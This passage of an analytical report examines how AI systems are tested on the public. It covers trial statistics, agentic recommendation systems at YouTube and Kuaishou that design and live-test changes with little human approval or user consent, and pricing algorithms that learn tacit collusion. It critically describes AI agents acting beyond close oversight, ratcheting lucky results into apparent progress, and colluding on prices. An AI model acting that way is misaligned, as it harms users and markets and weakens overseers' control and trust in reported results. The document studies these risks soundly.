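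After a release to everyone, the developer can compare only the periods before and after, which can mislead. Suppose a service received 120, 110 and 100 complaints in the three weeks before a release and 95 in the week after. That is below the earlier average of 110, but complaints were already falling by ten a week and would have reached 90 if the trend had continued. The release may have made things worse. Wilder and Zhou recommend at least reporting such trends and any change in who uses the service. Projecting the trend forward improves the comparison, but something else that happened in the same week may have affected the number of complaints.

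A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over it. The developer can offer a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. Although nobody can stop the release, other people can still run sound controlled experiments, in the statistician's sense, within it. For instance, a university could give a random half of its students an app built on the downloaded model and compare how much the two halves learn.

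### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose that 10,000 people use a new system and none of them comes to harm. If each had the same independent chance $p$ of harm, the probability of a clean result among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

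Medical researchers call this the rule of three. For 10,000 people, the upper 95% bound is 3 in 10,000, and that rate among a billion users would mean 300,000 people harmed. The trial does not predict this number, but it cannot rule it out. To bring the bound down to 1,000 people in a billion, the developer would need three million users without a single case. (The shortcut fails for very small numbers. The shuttle made four flights with ejector seats, for which the exact bound is about 53%, so those flights alone were a poor reason to remove the seats.)

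The calculation makes several assumptions, and real trials often break them:

- **The developer would have noticed the harm.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked, in how many people and for how long. A company that counts only complaints may record zero because injured users did not complain.
- **The trial's users resemble the later public.** The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 100 of the 10,000 users were teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 3%.
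- **Users are independent.** If the 10,000 people belong to 100 schools and a school's pupils tend to get into trouble together, the trial is worth much less than 10,000 separate observations.
- **The system stays the same** during the trial and after it.

Developers can make a similar calculation for requests instead of people. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate found in testing by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures. It presents the result as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial behaviour. This is a large omission for a public chatbot, because a user who finds a way to make it fail can tell thousands of others.

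Statistical forecasting may reduce the number of tests needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a small beta test can miss failures simply because public use involves far more queries, even of the same kind. Its method measures risk on a continuous scale rather than relying on a count of failures, since repeated sampling can reveal that a query has a low but nonzero chance of producing, say, instructions for making chlorine gas. It then extrapolates how the risk grows with the number of queries.

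A forecast like this can fail if some rare type of failure is missing from the test altogether. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the condition. Let a hidden type of behaviour make up a share $\epsilon$ of all cases, with $m$ cases in the test and $N$ in public use. The danger arises when

$$m\epsilon \ll 1 \quad\text{and}\quad N\epsilon \gtrsim 1$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in ten million, a test of 10,000 cases has a 0.1% chance of containing an example, while a billion uses would contain about 100. The forecast is then based only on ordinary cases. No statistical method can extrapolate from a kind of failure that is missing from its data, so developers also need people to search for such failures deliberately.

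### How many people a comparison needs

Many harms also happen to people who never use the product, so a developer testing for them cannot expect to see zero cases. The drug study *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. A chatbot developer has the same difficulty with suicide or psychosis, which occur in any large population.

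Suppose that a serious harm affects 1.0 in 10,000 users of the old version and 1.5 in 10,000 users of the new one. A standard rule of thumb, which *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) sets out, gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.000125 \times 0.999875}{(0.00005)^2} \approx 800{,}000$$

Here $p$ is the average of the two rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The factor of 16, which is rounded, gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a true difference of $\delta$. With 800,000 people in each group, the developer would expect 80 cases in one and 120 in the other. Chance alone typically moves the gap between the groups by about 14 cases, so a gap of 40 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 people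 in each group, the developer would expect 1 case in one and 1.5 in the other, too few to draw a conclusion.

The formula assumes equal groups of independent users, one outcome and a single analysis of the data. If the developer checks the data every day and stops at the first alarming or reassuring result, the error rates no longer hold, unless the developer uses a method designed for repeated checks.

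This test is bigger than any laboratory panel, which supports the claim that some facts emerge only from public use. But if the new version is worse, about 40 more people in its group will come to harm than would have with the old one. Releasing it to a billion people without the test would harm about 50,000 more. In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) frame this as choosing the test with the highest expected gain in information, minus the expected ethical harm and the cost. They mention Tesla's testing of self-driving systems on California roads, which drew wide criticism over crashes, as a case where the evaluation itself endangered people. Someone still has to decide how many injuries a given gain in information would justify. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that adding up harm across people can hide who suffers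 it.

### When one group's treatment affects the other

All of these formulas assume that one participant's outcome does not depend on which version another participant gets. When it does, statisticians call this interference.

In one test on a recommendation service, the experimenters changed the algorithm for some users so that it recommended recent content more often, and those users consumed more of it. The control group also consumed more recent content, although its algorithm had not changed. Both algorithms learned from the same pool of data, to which the first group had added evidence that people like recent content. Friends passing on recommendations were an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters had assigned whole countries to one version or the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues named this effect "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of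 Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

Suppose recent content would make up 20% of viewing if everyone had the old algorithm and 30% if everyone had the new one. In the test, shared data might raise the control group's share to 24% and lower the new algorithm's group to 28%. The developer would then measure an effect of 4 percentage points, when the true effect of a full release is 10.

The test can pick the wrong winner, so its errors can matter even to a developer that only wants to know which algorithm is better, not by how much. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a simple type of learning algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options, such as videos, without knowing which is best on average. An algorithm's regret is what it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

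A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. When it learns only from its own data, it can drop an excellent video after one unlucky showing, and its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$, the number of rounds. A good exploring algorithm sometimes tries other options. These trials add some regret, but the total grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In an A/B test with shared data, the greedy algorithm benefits from the other's trials without incurring their regret. Its own regret stops growing, so it appears to win. If the developer then releases it to everyone, exploration stops and its performance collapses. This error does not arise when the worse algorithm explores too much, because the better one still wins when they share data.

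Keeping the two groups' data apart would remove the bias, but each algorithm would have less to learn from, and the company would have to maintain two sets of data and models. Switching all users back and forth between the algorithms creates a different problem, because a customer may see a product under one and buy it under the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a compromise in which each algorithm trains on the pooled data but gives more weight to data that its own group was likely to produce.

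A gradual rollout can at least reveal the problem. Li and colleagues suggest tracking the average outcome for all users as more of them receive the algorithm that seems better. If that average gets worse, the algorithm is probably the wrong choice. A developer comparing two learning rules on the same users should therefore check the overall average as well as the gap between groups.

Frozen models do not learn from the pool, but their tests can suffer interference in other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of spillovers within teams and school classes. It also warns that people in the control group may quietly use an AI system on their own. Interference is inherent in tests of pricing algorithms, because one seller's price cut takes customers from the others.

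### Slow harms and changing systems

A two-week test on a million people produces about 38,000 user-years of experience, but no participant has used the system for longer than two weeks. If dependence on a chatbot takes six months to develop, adding more people will not reveal it. The developer would have to keep a random group on the old version for at least that long, because once everyone has the new version there is no group left to compare against.

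Short tests also encourage developers to use a proxy metric, an easily measured substitute for the outcome they want. Wilder and Zhou cite health projects that measure whether people engage with messages because it is harder to track whether their health improves. They ask researchers to show what evidence connects the two. People who return to a chatbot every day may find it useful or may be becoming dependent on it, and a count of daily visits doesn't distinguish between these cases.

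Results also stop applying when the system under test changes. According to Kroes, such a change ends the experiment or starts a different one. A developer can still test the learning rule of a model that learns online, as Li, Wang and Wang do theoretically. Their algorithms use fixed rules to change their choices with every new result.

If 10,000 people all talk to one shared learner, they have tested its learning rule only once, because when that learner goes wrong, it goes wrong for all of them, as Tay did. To estimate how often the rule fails, the developer would need many separate copies, each learning from its own group of users. Wilder and Zhou make a similar point about algorithms that work at the level of a school or hospital, where researchers have to randomise whole institutions.

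A controlled experiment is even harder when a system rewrites its own learning rule, because the developer can hold fixed only the process that writes the rules. One trial of that process is a full run of rewriting and learning. Researchers can easily repeat such runs in a simulator, but each repetition on the public requires a new group of people and enough time for the harms to appear.

Outside researchers have less power to keep a system constant. In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) rank types of experiments on how people interact with AI. They expect researchers to have the most control over the algorithm when they build it for the study, and the least when they study a commercial system in its natural setting. Researchers therefore often have to choose between a system they can keep constant and the one people actually use.

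### Proposals for stricter standards

Researchers in machine learning have begun to ask for field experiments that meet the standards of medicine and economics. Wilder and Zhou argue that because such experiments directly affect participants, researchers have a duty to learn as much as possible from each one. They want authors to declare whether they preregistered a study, meaning that they published their plan for the sample, outcomes and analysis before collecting data. Without such a plan, someone who searches through enough outcomes will find an impressive one by chance. Many journals in other fields require preregistration for field experiments, but machine-learning conferences do not. Wilder and Zhou also want authors to calculate the smallest effect the trial could detect, justify their choice of outcomes, and plan in advance how to find groups that fare better or worse than average.

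*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system. It treats each result as evidence about a particular model version, task and group of users, not about AI in general. For novel causal claims, it lowers the accepted false-positive rate from the usual 5% to 0.5%.

This threshold is sensible for a company claiming that its product helps people, but it is less suitable for detecting harm. Withdrawing a product should usually require less evidence than praising it. In the example with rates of 1.0 and 1.5 per 10,000, the stricter threshold raises the number of people needed in each group from about 800,000 to 1.3 million. If the developer kept the smaller groups, its chance of detecting the increase would fall from 80% to about 50%.

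The five principles behind these guidelines concern the validity and openness of findings. A trial could satisfy all five and still cause irreversible harm, so meeting them makes a trial controlled only in the statistical sense. The proposals also rely largely on reviewers and publishers for enforcement, but a company that tests a product on its own users does not have to submit the results to either.

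## Systems that write new learning rules and test them on users

Recommendation systems choose which videos, posts or products people see in an app. Companies have long used A/B tests to compare versions of these systems, and some now let AI agents write the new versions. YouTube and Kuaishou, a short-video and shopping app, have published detailed accounts of doing this. These are among the best-documented cases of self-generating learning systems tested on the public, but both accounts come from the developers, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

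### YouTube's two loops

YouTube's ranking model orders the videos offered to each viewer. Its engineers want viewers to be satisfied over the long term, but signs of satisfaction take days or weeks to appear and are hard to interpret. They therefore train the model on a proxy reward calculated from what viewers do during a visit.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the result as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training finds the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest loss on the logged data $D$:

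$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{proxy}}(D; \theta, \Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the choices that engineers make before training. They include the optimizer, which converts errors into changes in the weights, the architecture, which is the structure of the network, and the definition of the reward. At the upper level, the aim is to find the choices whose trained model does best on the live metrics $M$, while keeping costs $G$ such as training time within a limit $C$:

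$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi M(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\Phi) \le C$$

Engineers used to search for $\Phi$ by hand. In the new system, agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do it in two loops.

The fast loop involves no new tests on viewers. Every five minutes, an offline agent runs to propose changes, start training runs on the latest day's user data and score the results. It acts as one of three specialists, for the optimizer, the architecture or the reward. The optimizer and architecture specialists can compare candidates by their loss, but the reward specialist can't, because a model trained to predict only clicks has an easier task, and therefore a lower loss, than one trained to predict both clicks and satisfaction. The reward specialist instead searches the user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also hold their attention longer. It then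 scores each new reward by measures such as how well the trained model's predictions match the videos that people watched for a long time.

The slow loop runs once a day. An online agent ranks the candidates, trains the best few, assigns live traffic to them and collects the results. It stops testing any candidate that drops out of the top group. Both agents read an "Experiment Journal", which records every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. When it proposes new changes, the offline agent uses these records to avoid the kinds that scored well offline but then failed with viewers.

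The agents replaced an old optimizer, designed a new network layer and rewrote the reward to include whether a viewer is actively engaging with the site. The new reward raised a site-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and a metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%). Wang and colleagues do not name either metric. In another case, the agents had no offline score and adjusted four settings of the reward using only live tests on users. Within two weeks they had improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

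On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the human-made launches of the previous six months on the site-wide metric and 73% on the local one. This comparison covers only changes good enough to launch, so it is weak evidence of the quality of a typical idea from either source. The agents also had many more attempts, running on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process.

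According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only need to supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. If so, nobody has to approve an individual candidate before viewers receive it. They do not say who authorises a full launch, what the final reviewer checks or whether a reviewer has ever rejected a change.

### AgentX at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's system, which Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentX*, presented in June, works in four stages.

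1. A brainstorming agent proposes changes, using records of past experiments, documentation of the company's code, user data and research papers.
2. A developing agent writes the code and checks it in a dry run. New features must sit behind a switch that is off by default.
3. An evaluation agent handles the A/B test and recommends keeping the change, extending the test or discarding the change. It records the reasons for failures so that later proposals can avoid them.
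4. A further process revises the agents' own instructions.

One of Kuaishou's examples shows how live results affect the next proposal. The brainstorming agent suggested promoting videos that people share, save or replay. In the first live test, watch time rose by an unreliable 0.021%, while use among people aged 18 to 30 fell slightly. The evaluation agent concluded that some of this activity was noise, since viral or bait-like videos also get shared. The second version used the score

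$$S = B\,\bigl(1 + \beta(u)\,\max(P - \tau,\, 0)\bigr)$$

where $B$ is a base score built around viewing time, $P$ measures the sharing, saving and replaying, $\tau$ is a threshold below which $P$ has no effect, and $\beta(u)$ depends on how active the user is. Watch time rose by 0.071%.

This change altered the formula that ranks videos, not how the underlying models are trained, and the same seems true of most of AgentX's live tests. AgentX counts as a self-generating learning system mainly because of its fourth stage, in which one agent reads records of past work and diagnoses recurring faults, such as proposals that cite no evidence. A second agent then edits the instructions of the agent responsible. The system runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and adopts the new ones only if they score higher by a set margin and keep the rules on human review. The underlying language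 model does not change, and no users take part in these comparisons.

The brainstorming agent's score rose from 75% to 98% over five rounds. An AI evaluator gave these scores, which mostly reflect whether a proposal is complete and well argued. That is easier to judge than whether users will respond to it. During the live deployment, the number of experiments running at once grew from 15 to 60, and the number of launchable results grew from two to five a week. There were fewer launchable results per running experiment, but the company benefited from the larger total.

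People have more say at Kuaishou than in YouTube's account. Once a proposal has passed the automatic checks, a reviewer can approve it, send it back, defer it or reject it. The agents' published instructions also require a person to create each A/B test and to authorise the gradual rollout of its settings. But review and checking removed few ideas on grounds of risk. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 64.7% needed a setting that another experiment was already using. Only 1.2% fell into a category that combined weak hypotheses, danger to guardrail metrics and a likely lack of effect. (Each idea had only one recorded reason, and this category came near the end of the order of priority, so the figure may be too low.)

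In a three-week deployment, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live users and ten qualified for full rollout. Eight of the ten concerned the main video feed, where Kuaishou reports a cumulative gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app. The other two concerned local services, and the company values them at more than 100 million yuan a year, assuming that effects measured over at most three weeks will last for a year. Engineers' ideas succeeded more often, at 5.1% against 2.7% for AgentX, but each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer.

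### Why developers go live

Developers test on users because offline scores often fail to predict how people will respond. In a separate study, AgentX combined parts of published recommendation models and completed 180 training runs. On public datasets, 104 of the resulting models beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own ranking algorithm. The company chose 22 for live tests. Five had positive results, and two qualified for launch.

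An agent can raise its offline score without reliably improving live results, as Meta found. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the model behind search suggestions. The first version optimized for more accurate click predictions. It scored well on searches where the user was obviously heading for a particular page, but these gains did not reliably carry over to live use. For the second version, the engineers chose a new offline score by checking which measures had matched live results in earlier experiments. The agents then tested 1,097 candidates offline and accepted 325 changes. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 percentage points, in a live test of more than a week.

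Meta's case also shows how much work a developer can do before involving the public. The 1,097 candidates led to a single live test of one combined model. The offline score was useful because people had calibrated it against earlier live tests, so the method reduces the need for public testing but does not remove it.

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a fully contained version of the same work. It gave agents existing recommendation models, a sandbox without internet access and 12 hours to improve the models. The final scores came from test data whose answers the agents never saw, so they could not fit their work to the test. The average improvement was 16.1%, mostly from tuning, changes to the training procedure and combining several models, with few new algorithms. However, the data record how people responded to what an earlier system showed them, so they are weak evidence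 of how people would respond to a very different feed.

This is a good reason to run some live tests, but it better supports testing a short list of well-screened candidates than running a search on the public. YouTube's agents had no such screening when they tuned the reward by live results alone. They changed only four numbers, which probably limited the danger, but a system free to rewrite the whole reward in the same way would not have that limit.

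### How many of the improvements are real

A system that tests many ideas will find some that work only by luck. Suppose that an agent tests 100 changes, all of them useless, at the usual two-sided 5% level. About five will show a statistically significant effect by chance, half of them for the worse and half for the better. Two or three useless changes will therefore look like improvements. The chance of getting at least one is

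$$1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 92\%$$

AgentX tested 100 changes on live users, and ten qualified for launch. That is about four times what luck alone would produce, so most of the ten probably did raise the metrics, though two could still easily be flukes. Kuaishou also required a minimum effect size, which should remove some false successes, but the evaluation agent can extend an inconclusive test, which tends to let more through. Lao and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests or for these extensions.

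This calculation is harder for YouTube because Wang and colleagues report nine changes without saying how many others went live. The new reward's effect on the local metric is about seven standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical chance variation in a result), which is too far to be explained by luck after any plausible number of attempts. Its site-wide effect is only about three standard errors from zero, which would be less convincing if the agents had tried several hundred changes.

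Even real improvements look larger than they are when a developer keeps only the changes that pass a test. Suppose that many changes each have a true effect of 0.05% and that each test has a standard error of 0.03%. A result must exceed about 0.059% to count as significant, so roughly 38% of the tests will pass, and their average measured effect will be about 0.08%. Adding up these measured gains therefore overstates the total improvement. Kuaishou's 0.561% is a cumulative figure, and the company does not say whether it checked the total by comparing users who had all eight changes with users who had none.

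The problem gets worse if each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found this risk in a system they built for a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. When a change scored well enough in a single offline run, the system adopted it and measured later changes against it, so a lucky result could become part of the baseline. *AutoLR* calls this the "KEEP ratchet", because a series of such results produces a line that only goes up and looks like progress. The software could adjust the threshold for random variation between runs, but this feature was switched off during the audited period. Engineers at NetEase still decide which candidates go into live tests, which gives them a chance to catch the error. An agent that adopted its own live winners would build the same error into what the public sees.

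The simplest remedy is to retest every apparent improvement on new users. A useless change has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement in one test, but only about a 0.06% chance of doing so in both. The second test delays real improvements, but it requires no new methods, and the new users see only changes that have already passed one test.

### Guardrails, stopping and reversal

A third system, also from Kuaishou, has much tighter limits. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look for poor shopping recommendations, such as a list with three nearly identical massagers. The agents leave the ranking model unchanged and can adjust only the rules applied after ranking, through four types of action. For example, an update can move the threshold for treating two products as similar by at most 0.15. Ordinary software rejects anything outside these bounds. A permitted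 change must then fix the cases that prompted it, cause no serious problems when replayed on past traffic, satisfy a human reviewer and pass an A/B test. If it breaches a guardrail in the live test, the system rolls it back.

SR-Agent cannot change how the ranking model learns, so it is not a self-generating learning system in the full sense. It is a useful comparison because a person can list in advance everything an update can do, which is impossible for an agent that writes new code.

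| | YouTube | AgentX | SR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Yes, but no group sizes or test lengths | Yes, with checks that the groups match beforehand | Yes, with 2.5% of traffic getting the changes for a month |
| Harm measures | An unnamed guardrail in the agent's instructions | Different guardrails for each line of business, with exceptions | Signs of repetitive or tiring lists, and unnamed guardrails |
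| Stopping | The agent drops candidates that fall in its ranking | A halt if monitoring finds instability, then a verdict on the results | A halt at any failed check |
| Reversal | Not discussed beyond ending a test | A switch for each new feature | Rollback after a guardrail breach |
| What users were told | No information | No information | No information |

All three have the comparison group a controlled experiment needs, and their measurement is better than in most product launches. Neither YouTube nor AgentX reports whether competing models learned from each other's users, which can distort the difference between the groups.

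The protection against harm is weaker. YouTube's published guardrail is a one-line instruction for the online agent to keep an unnamed metric from rising by more than 1%. Wang and colleagues describe no separate software that enforces it. The agent also decides when to stop a test by how promising the candidate is, ending the test when better candidates come along. A change that harmed viewers while raising the main metrics could stay near the top of the ranking.

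Kuaishou's "guardrail veto" for AgentX allows exceptions. The evaluation agent combines several business measures into one score, so a change can pass even if one of them falls. Severe deterioration blocks the change, but moderate deterioration sends it to a review, where it can pass if the gain is large enough. Kuaishou has reason to be lenient, because a strict veto could block many harmless changes. If a company checked 20 independent guardrails and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless changes would set off at least one.

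Another Kuaishou system makes the trade-off explicit. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, rank live experiments by a score which, slightly simplified, is

$$U = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_k w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k)$$

where the first sum covers changes in the main business metrics, the second covers losses on the guardrails, the $w$ terms are weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for losses. With all weights at 1 and $\lambda = 2$, a 0.5% gain in sales outweighs a 0.2% loss on a guardrail. The system does treat guardrails as firm limits when it chooses a strategy to test, but in this score a large enough gain can compensate for any loss. Meta made a similar choice by hand when its new search model made pages load more slowly and the company launched it anyway.

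A company can reasonably accept an extra half second of loading time in exchange for better results. Weighing gains against losses this way would work poorly for serious harm, because small gains to millions of people could outweigh severe damage to a few. None of these papers reports a measure of such damage, for instance to sleep or mental health, so they don't show whether any occurred.

Rollback works well for software of this kind. Turning off a switch quickly restores the old ranking, and most effects of one bad feed are presumably small. But rollback does not erase what the agents have learned from the test, and Kuaishou deliberately keeps the results of failed experiments to guide later ones.

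None of the three papers describes telling users that they were in an experiment or that an AI agent had written what they were testing, or giving them a way to decline. The companies' terms of service may mention testing, but the papers do not discuss this.

### Whether more time in an app benefits the user

Live tests measure what people do instead of estimating it from an offline score, but they don't measure whether those actions are good for people. The companies treat time in an app, searches and sales as the outcome, but these are also proxy metrics if the aim is to benefit users.

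A 0.561% increase is about 40 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours a day in the app, which few people would notice. Across 100 million such users, it comes to about 1.1 million hours a day, taken from sleep, work, friends, other apps or boredom. Whether this is a benefit depends on what it replaced and how people feel about it afterwards.

The companies' measure has some merit, since nobody forces people to keep watching, and a feed full of videos they dislike would probably drive them away. Companies can also easily record time for everyone, whereas only some users answer surveys. But people can also watch out of habit, or because they expect something from a video that never comes. AgentX's own evaluation agent found that bait-like videos inflate sharing and replays, so it filtered that signal and tied the ranking more closely to viewing time, which bait can also inflate. Meta's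 measure has a similar weakness, since a person who fails to find something may search again. Meta did check what people did after searching, and those results leaned positive.

Some of the gains have even less to do with what is good for users. In one AgentX experiment, a second AI system studied users' histories and profiles to find advertising interests that the app was not yet serving. It inferred, for example, that a person who drove for a living and had searched for vehicle prices would be a good target for car advertisements. AgentX then gave the matching advertisements higher priority, and revenue from a large group of users rose by 4.7%. Some of those people may have been glad to see the advertisements, but revenue also rises when people buy things they later regret.

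YouTube's stated goal, long-term satisfaction, is closer to the right one, and survey answers are among the roughly 100 signals that engineers and agents can use to design a reward. The published results do not name the two metrics, so they do not show whether satisfaction improved. A company could find out with the A/B tests it already runs. Some weeks later, it could ask a random sample from each group whether their time in the app had been well spent, or let them try both feeds and choose which to keep. If the group with the new feed spent more time in the app but more often chose to go back to the old one, the extra time would be hard to count as a benefit.

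## Effects on markets that a single trial cannot measure

The developer of a video app can learn a good deal about a new feed by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. A trial of pricing software is harder to interpret because firms respond to one another. When one petrol station changes its prices, the station across the road gains or loses customers and may change its own prices. A trial at one firm also leaves competitors setting prices in the old way. If the software does harm only when competitors use it too, the trial will not reveal that harm, even with more customers or more weeks.

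### A trial at one of two petrol stations

The numbers in this example are invented. Stations A and B face each other across a road. Each adds a margin to the cost of a litre. If one station's margin is $m_i$ cents and its rival's is $m_j$, it sells

$$q_i = 24 - 2m_i + m_j$$

thousand litres a day. Both start at 8 cents, sell 16,000 litres and earn €1,280. Neither can earn more by changing its margin while the other stays at 8 cents, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium and that serves here as the competitive outcome. If both charged 12 cents, each would sell only 12,000 litres but earn €1,440.

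A software company sells a program that tries a margin of 12 cents on the first day of each month. It keeps the higher margin if that day's profit rises and otherwise goes back to 8 cents. If the rival later charges less, the program matches the lower margin the next day.

| Stations with the program | Margins on the test day | A's profit that day | Margins for the rest of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
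| A only | A 12 cents, B 8 cents | €960 | Both 8 cents |
| A and B | Both 12 cents | €1,440 | Both 12 cents |

A month's trial at A alone looks harmless. The test day goes badly, the program returns to 8 cents, and A's margin averages about 8.1 cents for the month. But once both stations use the program, margins rise by half, to 12 cents, and stay there. Suppose B's owner then overrides the program and cuts B's margin to 9 cents. B earns €1,620 that day, €180 more than before. A's program matches the cut, and both stations then earn €1,350 a day, €90 less than at 12 cents, so B's gain is gone after two days.

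Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they need to run their tests on the same day, which is plausible if they come from the same supplier. If the dates differed, every test would fail as A's did. Economists have therefore asked whether programs that learn for themselves can reach high prices without testing on the same day.

### Learning programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates how much profit, now and later, will follow from each price in each situation. In the main version there were 15 possible prices, and a program remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period. That gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After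 each period, the program updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

$s$ is the situation, $a$ the price chosen, $\pi$ the profit just earned and $s'$ the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ is the weight given to future profit. A program starts with no knowledge of the market and can communicate with its rival only through prices. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. Its learning rule never changes, so this is online learning rather than a self-generating learning system.

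Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is average profit once the programs have settled, $\pi^N$ is profit in the competitive outcome and $\pi^M$ is profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In their representative case it was about 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

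High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut sharply in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. Profits also fell most of the way to that level when the programs gave little weight to the future. The high prices therefore seem to depend on the threat of retaliation, as they do in a human cartel, though nobody designed the threat. Economists call this tacit collusion because it involves no communication.

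Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the code in another programming language and got the same range of profit gains and the same price wars. A programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the simulated market is no more realistic than before.

The most serious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With middling settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs before using them. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new opponents. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. So a program's behaviour with one rival poorly predicted its behaviour when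 it first faced another, which also makes such programs difficult to certify in advance. Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the competitors in their experiments were programs of the same type, which may make coordination easier than in a real market.

### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Economists could look for its effects in public price data, but they could not see which stations had bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary of the accepted paper with the same title, list four signs: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers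 counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example by having more ambitious managers. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, on the theory that head offices help with the cost. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and there they were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. (This is the margin, not the pump price. On an 8-cent margin, 40% is about 3 cents a litre.)

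Much of this had already appeared in the simulation. In markets where all stations adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The software had no effect on margins at stations without competitors. If it had raised margins elsewhere just by forecasting demand better, those stations should have gained too.

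The German evidence suggests that software on sale had such effects in a real market within a few years, which the simulation could not show. But the evidence is indirect, because a station's pricing might change abruptly for other reasons, and a head office that paid for software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. To explain the results, though, such a policy would have to raise margins only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. The data also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program, or what any program had learned. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved.

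Adoption by a single firm may also do harm. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, finds in a theoretical model that software designed by an outside supplier weakens competition even when only one firm adopts it, and more so as others follow. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise without collusion if one firm reprices faster than another, because the slower firm has less reason to cut its price when it knows its rival will respond at once. In both models, a trial at one firm could detect some harm, but in Harrington's it would understate the effect of wider adoption.

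### Language models as price-setters

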